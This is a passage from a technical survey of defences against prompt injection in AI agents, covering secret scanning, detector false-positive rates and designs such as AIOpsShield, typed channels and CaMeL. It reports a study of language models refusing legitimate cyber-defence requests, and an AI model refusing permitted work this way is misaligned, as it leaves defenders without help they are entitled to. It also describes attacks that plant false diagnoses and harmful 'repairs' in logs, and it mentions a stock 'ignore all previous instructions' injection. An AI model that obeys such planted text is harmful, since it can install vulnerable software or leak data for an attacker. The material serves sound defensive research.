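Strings with the same form can have very different consequences. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives the example of Google's API keys, which all start with `AIzaSy`. Developers are supposed to put Google Maps keys in public web pages, but anyone who finds a Gemini key can use it to run up a bill. GitHub's default block lets both through because a single pattern can't be used to distinguish them. Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, searched 224 million public repositories and tested the credentials it found. Of the 543,699 that still worked, 51.8% had a form that the default block doesn't recognise. Any list of data types is likely to have similar gaps, so a filter also needs a rule for strings that match nothing on the list.

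A scanner can also identify a string correctly and still raise a useless alarm. When GitHub scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it got more than 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 came from five repositories and concerned test data, old credentials and realistic fakes, none of which worked. For the rest, GitHub's engineers checked whether each credential was still active by sending a single harmless request to the service that had issued it. An agent's filter could similarly use Git to check whether a supposed commit hash matches a commit in the project.

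The scanner figures also don't measure how well scanners handle deliberate disguise. An attacker might try to make data look like a hash, while a developer who leaves a password in a file by mistake isn't trying to hide it that way.

### Labelling random strings in logs

The technique scanners use to find dangerous strings can also filter out harmless ones. Adobe's *stringlifier* is an open-source Python module that finds random strings in text and replaces each with a label for its type. Adobe suggests using it to clean logs, find exposed credentials and prepare application data for machine learning.

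Stringlifier's guide shows a long command that starts a virtual machine. The tool replaces the network address with a label for IP addresses, the value of the `pass` setting with a label for random strings, and two identifiers with a label for UUIDs. It leaves the names of the program and its settings unchanged. A filter trained on prose would probably work better on the result, because the unpredictable parts are gone and the text uses fewer tokens. The agent would still receive the original command.

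Two details of the example show that such labels are only approximate. Stringlifier labelled the second identifier a UUID, although it has 33 characters and a UUID has 36. A strict pattern would have rejected it, but the looser match is helpful if a log has cut off the end. Stringlifier also labelled `NlcXVpYWRvcg` a random string. Without its first two characters, this is base64 for "quiador", so it seems to be a piece of encoded text. These letters are harmless, but a filter that removed every string with that label could also remove an encoded instruction before checking it. The filter should try to decode a string before replacing it with a label.

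Adobe warns that the module may not work well if a string's kind depends on the words around it. GitHub's experience suggests that this is often true of credentials. Labels for UUIDs and network addresses are safer because the string itself contains most of the evidence.

### A rule for each kind

Identifying the data first could greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs, a sliding window flagged all 2,000 that contained identifiers, and only ten of its 2,074 alarms were real. Suppose a first step recognises the identifiers in 95% of those 2,000 outputs and exempts them from the window test. The total then falls to 174 alarms, of which about 6% are real. At 99% recognition, it falls to 94, of which about 11% are real. Most of the remaining false alarms then come from ordinary text, so better identification would bring little further gain. The calculation assumes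 the first step never mistakes an attack for an identifier.

The table applies the approach to the build record shown at the beginning, with a few items added. The rules combine secret scanners' methods with the decoding checks described earlier.

| Item in the record | How the filter recognises it | Rule | Cost of getting the kind wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in the field `commit` | 40 hexadecimal digits in a field where Git puts a hash | Decode it as hexadecimal. If the result is readable text, judge the text. Otherwise let the hash through without a score. | A key that looks like a hash goes through unmasked. |
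| Base64 block in the field `artifact` | Base64 alphabet, sufficient length, and a known file type or readable text after decoding | Decode it and apply the rule for whatever is inside. Hold it back if it exceeds the size or depth limit. | The filter misses a message, or judges noise as if it were text. |
| Credential in a configuration file | A provider's prefix, or few characters per token next to a name such as `password` | Let the agent's tools use it, but mask it in anything the agent sends elsewhere. | A secret leaks, or a masked hash makes a later command fail. |
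| Log line | A date, a severity level and a fixed layout | Split it into fields. Replace identifiers with labels in the filter's copy and judge the free text as prose. | An outsider's text goes unread in a field that the filter skips. |
| Code comment | The programming language's comment marker | Remove the marker and judge the words like any other text from the same author. | The filter misses an instruction, or treats code as a strange sentence. |

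As with base64, the decoding check causes practically no false alarms on hashes. Only about one commit hash in 400 million decodes from hexadecimal entirely to printable characters.

Items are often nested, so the filter has to apply the rules from the outside in. Suppose the record includes a log line with a date, the word "ERROR", a commit hash, Rice's sample access key after "token=", and a message that a user typed into a form. The filter recognises the log line and splits it. The hash doesn't decode to text, so the filter lets it through. The key has a known prefix and 1.1 characters per token, so the filter marks it for masking if the agent later tries to send it anywhere. Only the user's message goes to the classifier trained on prose, which doesn't have to read the 64 characters of hash and key. If the line also contained a string that matched none of the rules, the filter would pass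 it to the broad classifier along with the message.

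## The case for limiting what data can carry

Even if a filter splits a log line correctly and decodes everything in it, a classifier still has to judge the message that a user typed into the form, and it will sometimes be wrong. Designers who take a fifth view assume that hostile text will sometimes get past any classifier, so they keep it away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, or they limit which actions it can lead to.

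On this view, who could have written a string matters more than what it looks like. An agent can read a 40-character hash without a check if Git computed it, because no outsider chose the characters, but the system treats the same characters like any other outside input if a stranger typed them into a form.

### What an outsider can write into a log

An agent that reads logs may be reading text that outsiders wrote, because the software that writes logs copies in part of what people send it. When somebody requests a page that doesn't exist, a web server typically records the requested address and the user agent, which is the text a browser sends to identify itself. A visitor can put almost any text in either field.

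The same is true of cloud storage, as Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*. File names, request parameters and user agents all come from whoever sends the request, and the provider records them word for word. They built a decoy storage folder that no legitimate user has any reason to open, and an agent that investigates anyone who opens it. An intruder who suspects a decoy can choose file names for that agent to read. The logging software is working properly when it records them, since an accurate log has to include what the intruder sent.

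Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues give examples of such logs in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025), a study of agents that run IT systems. Shortened, and with harmless values filled in, one line from a test social network looks like this:

`2025/06/13 14:17:29 [error] login.lua:51: User login failure: User: sam is not registered, client: 203.0.113.7, referrer: "/home"`

| Part of the line | What it is | Who decides what it contains |
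|---|---|---|
| `2025/06/13 14:17:29` | Time | The server |
| `[error]` | Severity | The server |
| `login.lua:51` | Program file and line number | The server |
| `User login failure: User: … is not registered` | Fixed wording | The application's developer |
| `sam` | Name typed at login | **Anyone who tries to log in** |
| `203.0.113.7` | Visitor's network address | The server, which takes it from the connection |
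| `"/home"` | Page the visitor claims to come from | **Anyone who sends a request** |

An outsider can write sentences in the name and referrer fields but not in the network address, though they can influence the address by using a different machine.

Pasquini and colleagues used fields like these to attack agents that respond to faults. Such an agent receives an alert, reads the telemetry (logs, measurements and records of requests), and proposes or carries out a repair. An attacker with no account or inside knowledge sends requests that fail, to make the application log errors. The requests also contain a false explanation of those errors and a harmful "repair", such as returning to an old software version with a known vulnerability.

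In 2025, 89.2% of 120 attempts succeeded. A larger version of the study, published in 2026, found that 90% of 180 attempts succeeded. The attack worked 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. Both models are old, and the trend suggests that newer ones would resist it better. More conventional injections, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, never worked on the agent most vulnerable to the main attack. That agent recognised about half of them as malicious and ignored most of the others.

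Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the false explanations, and a third detector, DataSentinel, caught 15%. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* offers two reasons. A typical injection gives the model a new task, while these texts only supply false evidence about the task it already has. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 were also trained mainly on ordinary prose, and the false explanations were inside log records. RSA Conference, whose research group led the study, does not consider the detectors broken, because the attack is so unlike the ones they were trained to recognise.

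### Cleaning telemetry before the agent reads it

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes whatever an outsider could have written, without trying to tell false explanations from true ones.

Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends requests to the application with a marker word, "CANARY", in every field it can fill. It then searches all the telemetry for the marker, including copies in base64. Any record that contains the marker has a field that outsiders can write to. Real input will not look like the word "CANARY", so for loosely structured records the tool replaces the marker with five different random strings. A language model then writes one pattern that matches all five versions and splits the record into named parts, and the tool labels the part that held the marker as untrusted. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

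When the agent later asks for a log, the tool replaces each untrusted value with a label and a number, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still distinguish 300 failed logins under one name from 300 under different names. Human operators can read the original log.

When Pasquini and colleagues reran the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none of them worked. They also tested normal diagnosis on twelve tasks, running each three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

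That is a small loss, but the test had little chance of showing a large one. Five of the twelve tasks failed every time even without cleaning, so they could not get worse. All twelve involved either a wrongly set network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed. If a program crashed whenever a name contained an apostrophe, the label would hide the apostrophe and make the cause much harder for the agent to find.

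AIOpsShield also leaves a record unchanged if it matches no template, so an attacker can still use any route into the logs that the setup missed. Pasquini and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to find one, because the defender can read the source code and usually knows more about the application. They still recommend checking the patterns by hand. Developers would presumably have to repeat the setup whenever a new release changed what the application logs.

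### Keeping outside text out of the record

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes avoiding the cleaning step by changing how software reports events. In this system, a program emits a record with fixed, typed fields. One record might show that the service "payments" went from ready to degraded, that one of its three copies is running, and that the reason is a crash loop. Longer free text, such as an error trace, goes into separate storage. The record keeps only a reference to the text and a hash that anyone can use to check that it has not changed.

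He and Yu report no successful injections in 50 attempts per configuration, though with so few attempts the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Their records also cut the tokens the agent had to read by 88.8%. But developers have to change the programs that write the logs, while AIOpsShield works with existing programs.

Manivannan and Alharthi suggest a milder measure for their decoy system, which they have not yet built. The system would keep the outsider's text but limit its length, neutralise special characters, and tell the model that the passage is data. Telling the model this looks weak by itself. *Kairos* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Marking untrusted text as data left the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 at 49.2%, compared with 47.0% for no defence.

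### Checking the action against the records

A system can also let an agent read hostile text but restrict what the agent may do afterwards. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) applies this to agents that defend a network. The agent investigates and submits a report in a fixed format. The system accepts the report only if it has the required fields, requests an action from an approved list, and names a target that appears in the telemetry the agent retrieved.

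In 18 trials against a simulated intrusion, 13 reports led to a block that contained the attack, 4 had the wrong format, and 1 included no request for action. The current version enforces only the first two conditions, and Barbieri and colleagues checked the third after each run. They did not test prompt injection.

Requiring the target to appear in the records would not have stopped the attack on IT agents, because the attacker had written the harmful repair into the log. This requirement works only if the system ignores fields that outsiders can write to. Even then, an attacker could make an innocent machine look suspicious and get the agent to block it. That would be a nuisance, but the approved list keeps the damage far below what an agent could do with free use of a command line.

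### Typed channels

An agent often needs some of the information in untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the text and passes data to a privileged model, which chooses the agent's actions without access to the text. The quarantined model can pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and items from a list the developer wrote. For example, it can pass a date as one of a set of time slots.

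The reasoning is that an instruction needs words, and these types can't hold words an attacker chose. This is true only if the developer also limits their size. The word "cat" is `636174` in hexadecimal, or 6,513,012 in decimal. A large enough number, or a long list of small ones, could carry a whole sentence to a model that decoded it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason.

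Their shopping agent shows how narrow a channel can be. The quarantined model gives each customer review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The 121 possible results are too few to encode an arbitrary ASCII character, which would take 128. The privileged model then receives only the median scores and the number of reviews.

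| Agent | What the quarantined model passes on | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores per review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | Time slots the other person suggested | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, size of the fix, file and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

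Each agent faced only one fixed injection text, which would normally be a poor test of a defence. This limitation matters less here because the privileged model never receives the text, however an attacker words it.

### CaMeL

An agent often has to handle text that it should not obey, such as a document it must summarise and email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which lets such text pass through the agent while hiding it from the model that plans.

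Suppose a user asks for some meeting notes to be summarised and sent to a colleague. The planning model reads only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary. An interpreter runs the program and gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools. If the notes contain an order to delete files, the second model may well repeat it in the summary, but the program has no step that deletes anything.

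An attacker could still try to change the data within a permitted step, for example by planting a false email address in the notes. CaMeL therefore labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. It can block private notes from being sent to an address that came from the notes themselves.

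*Kairos* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with three models:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) found much the same on that benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

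These drawbacks are much greater than *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests when it describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But both later tests come from papers that propose a rival defence, and in *Kairos* no human was available to approve an action that CaMeL had blocked. CaMeL also depends on good documentation. The planning model has to write code that reads a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit.

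In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the missing descriptions before testing systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss seems to shrink as models improve. The measured benefit may shrink too, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a separate test without any defence. However, those attacks were not tailored to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune.

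They also found that attacks could pass from one agent to another. In one experiment, a coordinating agent had a database agent fetch details of job applicants, then asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw it, but its program pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into the message for the third agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents ran CaMeL. Overall, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, all of them in this way. None succeeded once the agents passed instructions and data to one another separately.

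A single agent can similarly lose track of where text came from when it summarises its history to shorten it during a long session. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that if a summary inherits the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted log line makes the whole summary untrusted. If the summary drops the trust labels, later checks can't use them to tell which material is untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

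### When the text is the information

The most serious objection is that an agent often needs the words these methods withhold. Someone buying a jacket may want to know whether the zip lasts, and cannot learn that from two scores out of ten. A bug report may explain what the user did before the program failed. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often when it received only the type and location of the bug, and they attribute the drop to the missing description.

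CaMeL has a related problem with debugging, where the next step usually depends on the last error message. A program written in advance can include branches only for results that the planning model predicted. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of its tests on open-ended tasks for this reason.

Developers can recover some of the lost information by adding fields, such as a yes-or-no value for whether a review mentions a broken zip. But they have to know in advance what the agent will need, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to choose the fields for bug reports. Logs suit this approach better, because the system itself generates much of the information that helps with a diagnosis, such as the error code, the time and the line number.

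*Kairos* avoids the problem by letting the agent read everything and controlling only its effects, such as file changes and outgoing requests. If the agent tries to send public data to an address the user named, the system allows it. If the address came from an email the agent read, the system passes the decision to a second model. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, this version completed 85.1% of harmless tasks and let 2.7% of attacks succeed. When the system refused every doubtful action instead of using the second model, it completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. Much of its usefulness therefore depends on a model that also reads untrusted text and can be fooled by it. In a separate test with a weaker agent, attackers kept rewriting their text to get past the defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

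False information is harder for typed channels to stop than injected instructions. A seller who posts fake reviews can raise a product's scores without giving the agent any instructions, and Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent this. The attack on IT agents also relied on a false explanation. If that explanation led a quarantined model to choose "outdated software" from a list of causes, the privileged model might still make the wrong repair, although the attacker could no longer dictate which version to install. AIOpsShield stops this attack because the explanation never reaches any model.

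All of these methods protect a user from other people's text, but none stops a user from misusing the agent. CaMeL's planning model reads the user's whole request, including any base64 in it. If the user has encoded a request for malware, the model may decode it and help, and the labels and policies will not block this because the instruction came from the person the agent is supposed to obey.

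## How often filters flag harmless machine data, and why

Proponents of all five views accept that filters sometimes flag harmless machine-generated data, but they disagree about how much this matters. Rare false alarms are acceptable in exchange for having a single filter that reads everything, while frequent ones strengthen the case for decoding data or identifying its type first. The fix also depends on the cause, since a filter that reacts to stray words inside a hash needs a different repair from one that was never trained on JSON records.

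### Fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs

The best measurements come from Liu's tests of fifteen prompt-injection detectors. Liu measured false positives on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack in the data and recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks, and any flag on them is a false alarm.

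For comparison, Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 passages of ordinary text, about a third each from README files (the introductory documents of software projects), business emails and educational web pages. The table shows the share of harmless items that each detector flagged at its default threshold. As before, one flagged output is enough to block a task.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks blocked |
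|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
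| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

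Detectors' false-positive rates on machine data range from zero to 93.1%, so no single rate is typical. The median detector flagged 3.5% of AgentDojo outputs and 1.8% of τ-bench outputs. Four detectors flagged more than a quarter of the AgentDojo outputs, while five flagged under 1% on both benchmarks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and the password confirmation described earlier is a typical example.

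How often a filter flags prose is a poor predictor of how often it flags tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, from the security company Protect AI, flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, which would look excellent in most tests, but it flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs.

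Detectors rank similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu found a correlation of 0.67 between the two rankings, which means that roughly five out of six pairs of detectors came out in the same order. The rates themselves can still differ a lot. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of outputs on AgentDojo and 4.8% on τ-bench, so a developer would have to test a detector on the outputs of the agent it will protect.

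Liu did not measure the effect of hashes, base64 strings or long logs separately. The two benchmarks contain invented emails, transactions and customer records, which are tidier than real tool outputs. Liu did not test commercial detectors that run only on a vendor's servers, so the figures don't describe the filters on Claude or Amazon Bedrock. The sample of open detectors also leaves out two of the worst, which flagged every README passage. One of those two also flagged the sentence "The weather is nice today."

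### What is left at 1% false positives

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it only helps if attacks score higher than harmless outputs.

To test this, Liu planted attacks in both environments, repeated the same tool calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had earlier tried searching the outputs for the attack's text. But AgentDojo returns records in YAML format, which breaks long text over several lines, so the search missed every copy of one attack and those outputs were labelled harmless. A detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms. Anyone who measures false positives on machine data could make the same mistake.

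The next table shows the detection rates of eight of the detectors at a 1% false positive rate. It includes results on BIPIA, an older benchmark with hostile instructions inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
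| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Raising the threshold made some detectors nearly useless. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. At 1% false positives, it caught 2.1% of the attacks, because many harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks. A developer who chose PIGuard for an agent because of its 95.1% on BIPIA would have got a detector that missed nearly all of the AgentDojo attacks at that threshold.

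Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both built to screen untrusted content that reaches agents, did much better. Each flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs on both benchmarks and caught more than 70% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. This supports using one filter for everything, because it shows that a small filter can process structured data without constant false alarms. The support is weaker than it looks, though, because none of the attacks were tailored to the detector.

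Larger models were not clearly better. Liu tested two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by showing them the user's request and one tool output at a time and asking whether the output tried to make the assistant do something else. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks. At the default threshold, they flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of harmless τ-bench outputs, more than most of the small detectors.

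A threshold that flags 1% of one kind of harmless text can flag a very different share of another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three detectors so that each flagged 1% of a collection of harmless prompts. At those same thresholds, ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless emails and tables, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5% and the smaller one 2.7%. Prompt Guard 2's near-zero rates in Liu's tests therefore depend partly on its default threshold of 0.5. Biswas's threshold for the larger version was 0.004, and an operator who lowered the threshold that far to catch more attacks would lose much of the advantage of few false alarms.

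### How false alarms add up over a task

If a detector flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n outputs is

1 − (1 − f)^n

AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 outputs each and τ-bench tasks about 2.3. The table compares the formula's predictions with the share of tasks the detectors blocked.

| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, observed |
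|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| Prismor, τ-bench | 46.2% | 75.5% | 67.7% |

The formula's estimate is close for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo and too high for the others. One reason is that false alarms cluster, as suggested earlier. Another is that tasks differ in length, so using the average length makes the estimate slightly too high even when mistakes are independent. The formula is still a reasonable rough guide, and it shows how a detector that flags three in ten outputs can stop seven in ten tasks.

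The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% of AgentDojo outputs, which blocked only 2.1% of tasks. Real agent sessions are much longer than these tasks. At the same rate, a session of 200 outputs would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

That 0.6% comes from two flagged outputs out of 339, so the true rate could easily be half or double. Even a detector that flags none of 1,533 outputs could have a true rate of about 0.2%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, about a third of 200-output sessions would contain a false alarm. To keep that share to 5%, a detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless output in 3,900. Confirming such a low rate would take nearly 12,000 harmless outputs without a flag, several times as many as Liu had.

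Some detectors flag a lot of this data, and there are several possible reasons. The data may contain suspicious words by chance, the detector may have learned to associate certain words or forms with attacks, or the data may look unlike the text the detector was trained on.

### Chance words

In April 1996, a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Moderators still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem. Random identifiers can cause it too, since a long enough string of random letters is likely to contain an obscene word by chance.

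How often this happens depends on the alphabet. Base64 has 64 symbols, and two of them, the capital and the small letter, match a given letter if the filter ignores case. The chance that a particular four-letter word begins at a particular position is therefore

(2/64)^4 = 1/1,048,576

A filter that ignores case matches any given four-letter word about once per million characters of random base64, so a list of 100 such words produces about 95 matches per million characters. Each extra letter makes a match 32 times rarer. A three-letter word appears about once in 33,000 characters and a five-letter word such as "shell" about once in 34 million, so the short words on a list cause nearly all the false matches.

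Hexadecimal has only sixteen symbols, so it can spell fewer words, but those words appear much more often. The word "dead" appears in about one commit hash in 1,800, and "bad" appears in nearly one in 100. A log of 200 commits has about an 84% chance of containing "bad".

The thread *The word censor is crimping my style*, on the forum of the data-analysis company Metabase, describes a filter that staff had set up with a list of words common in spam. One user reported that it had blocked a comment because a GUID (another name for a UUID) in it contained the letters "cab". About one in 200 random UUIDs contains those letters. The filter had also flagged the word "vocabulary". Metabase's staff then changed it so that it no longer matched listed words inside IDs and unrelated words.

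Some programmers avoid the problem when they design identifiers. Sqids, a library that turns numbers into short random-looking IDs, checks each ID against a list of rude words in several languages, ignoring case, and generates a new one if it finds a match. Words of four or more letters match anywhere in an ID, but three-letter words match only if they are the whole ID. Otherwise, Sqids would have to reject far more IDs, because three-letter words appear much more often.

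Other designs change the alphabet instead. *Base32 for Humans* (Crockford and Davis, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a 32-symbol alphabet that Crockford first published in the early 2000s. It leaves out I, L and O because they resemble digits, and U partly because it "can produce accidental obscenities". This only reduces the risk, since the remaining letters can still spell "DAMN". Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, leaves out all the vowels when it generates random names. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, it uses the same letters for strings derived from hashes, to reduce "the chances of bad words". Google's plus codes, which identify places on a map, use characters chosen to avoid spelling words in more than 30 languages (Google, *Open Location Code*, 2015).

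These precautions show that words appear by chance often enough to bother engineers. They aren't evidence about safety filters, because they are mainly meant to spare human readers. The stated reason for the precaution in Sqids is that the IDs appear in public places such as web addresses.

Words that appear by chance in random text cannot explain the high flag rates in Liu's tests. If ProtectAI v2 worked like a list of 100 four-letter words, each τ-bench output would have to contain about 11,600 characters of random base64 for the filter to flag 66.9% of outputs by chance. The password confirmation that PIGuard flagged contains no random characters.

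A trained classifier might react to shorter pieces than a word list does. A tokenizer cuts a 40-character hash into a dozen or more fragments, some of which also occur in words. If the training data linked some of these fragments with harmful text, each could slightly raise the hash's score. The arithmetic and the forum case are enough to establish the explanation for simple word lists, but it is only a possibility for classifiers, because no published experiment seems to have measured whether word fragments inside hashes raise their scores.

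### Words and forms that filters have learned to suspect

A classifier learns from examples which features tend to go with attacks, so it can flag harmless text that has the same features. Researchers have measured this fairly directly for words, using NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. Biswas found that, at thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and the smaller one 13%.

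Language models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, apparently for the same reason. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for legitimate defence. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of eleven security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others.

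The words may have caused only part of the difference. Requests that mention exploits also tend to involve riskier tasks, and Campbell and colleagues did not compare each request with a version that avoided the terms. They did make that comparison for statements of permission, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side). The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained such a statement and 13.7% of the same requests rewritten without it. A truthful statement of permission apparently made refusals more likely, perhaps because people who try to trick a model often claim to have permission.

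Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals, using either the security terms and statements of permission in a request or its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is chance. The terms and statements gave an AUC of only 0.572, while the embeddings gave 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models respond to how close a request is in meaning to harmful ones, and not only to keywords.

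That is probably right, but part of the gap arises because the terms are rare. Judging from the reported rates, only about 120 of the 2,390 conversations contained any of the eleven terms, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals involved none of them. The terms therefore can't predict most of the refusals, even if they have a strong effect in the conversations where they occur.

The study is also limited to three models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and it measured refusals by the models themselves, not by separate filters. Its automatic method for recognising refusals agreed with human reviewers on 80% of a sample and found more refusals than they did, so the true rates are probably lower.

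Campbell and colleagues report no refusals for log analysis, but their method may have missed some. They assigned each conversation to the first category whose keywords matched, and log analysis was last on the list, so a request to search a log for malware or for a password hash would have counted under another category.

They also faced the Scunthorpe problem in their own analysis, so their search for security terms matched only whole words and skipped "PowerShell", the name of an ordinary Windows tool. One of the eleven terms was "c2", short for the command-and-control servers that attackers use to direct malware. If the search had matched parts of words, it would have found "c2" in about one commit hash in seven.

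Filters can also flag harmless instructions. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 100 harmless rule files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project. A detector that asks GPT-5 to judge the text flagged 34% of them. Wang and colleagues explain that rule files resemble prompt injections because they consist largely of instructions. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 3%, although it had flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's records. It seems to flag harmless prose instructions much less often than harmless structured data.

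Filters could learn to treat certain data formats as suspicious, just as they can with certain words. This could happen if they are trained on many encoded attacks but few harmless hashes, which might explain Anthropic's warning about commit hashes.

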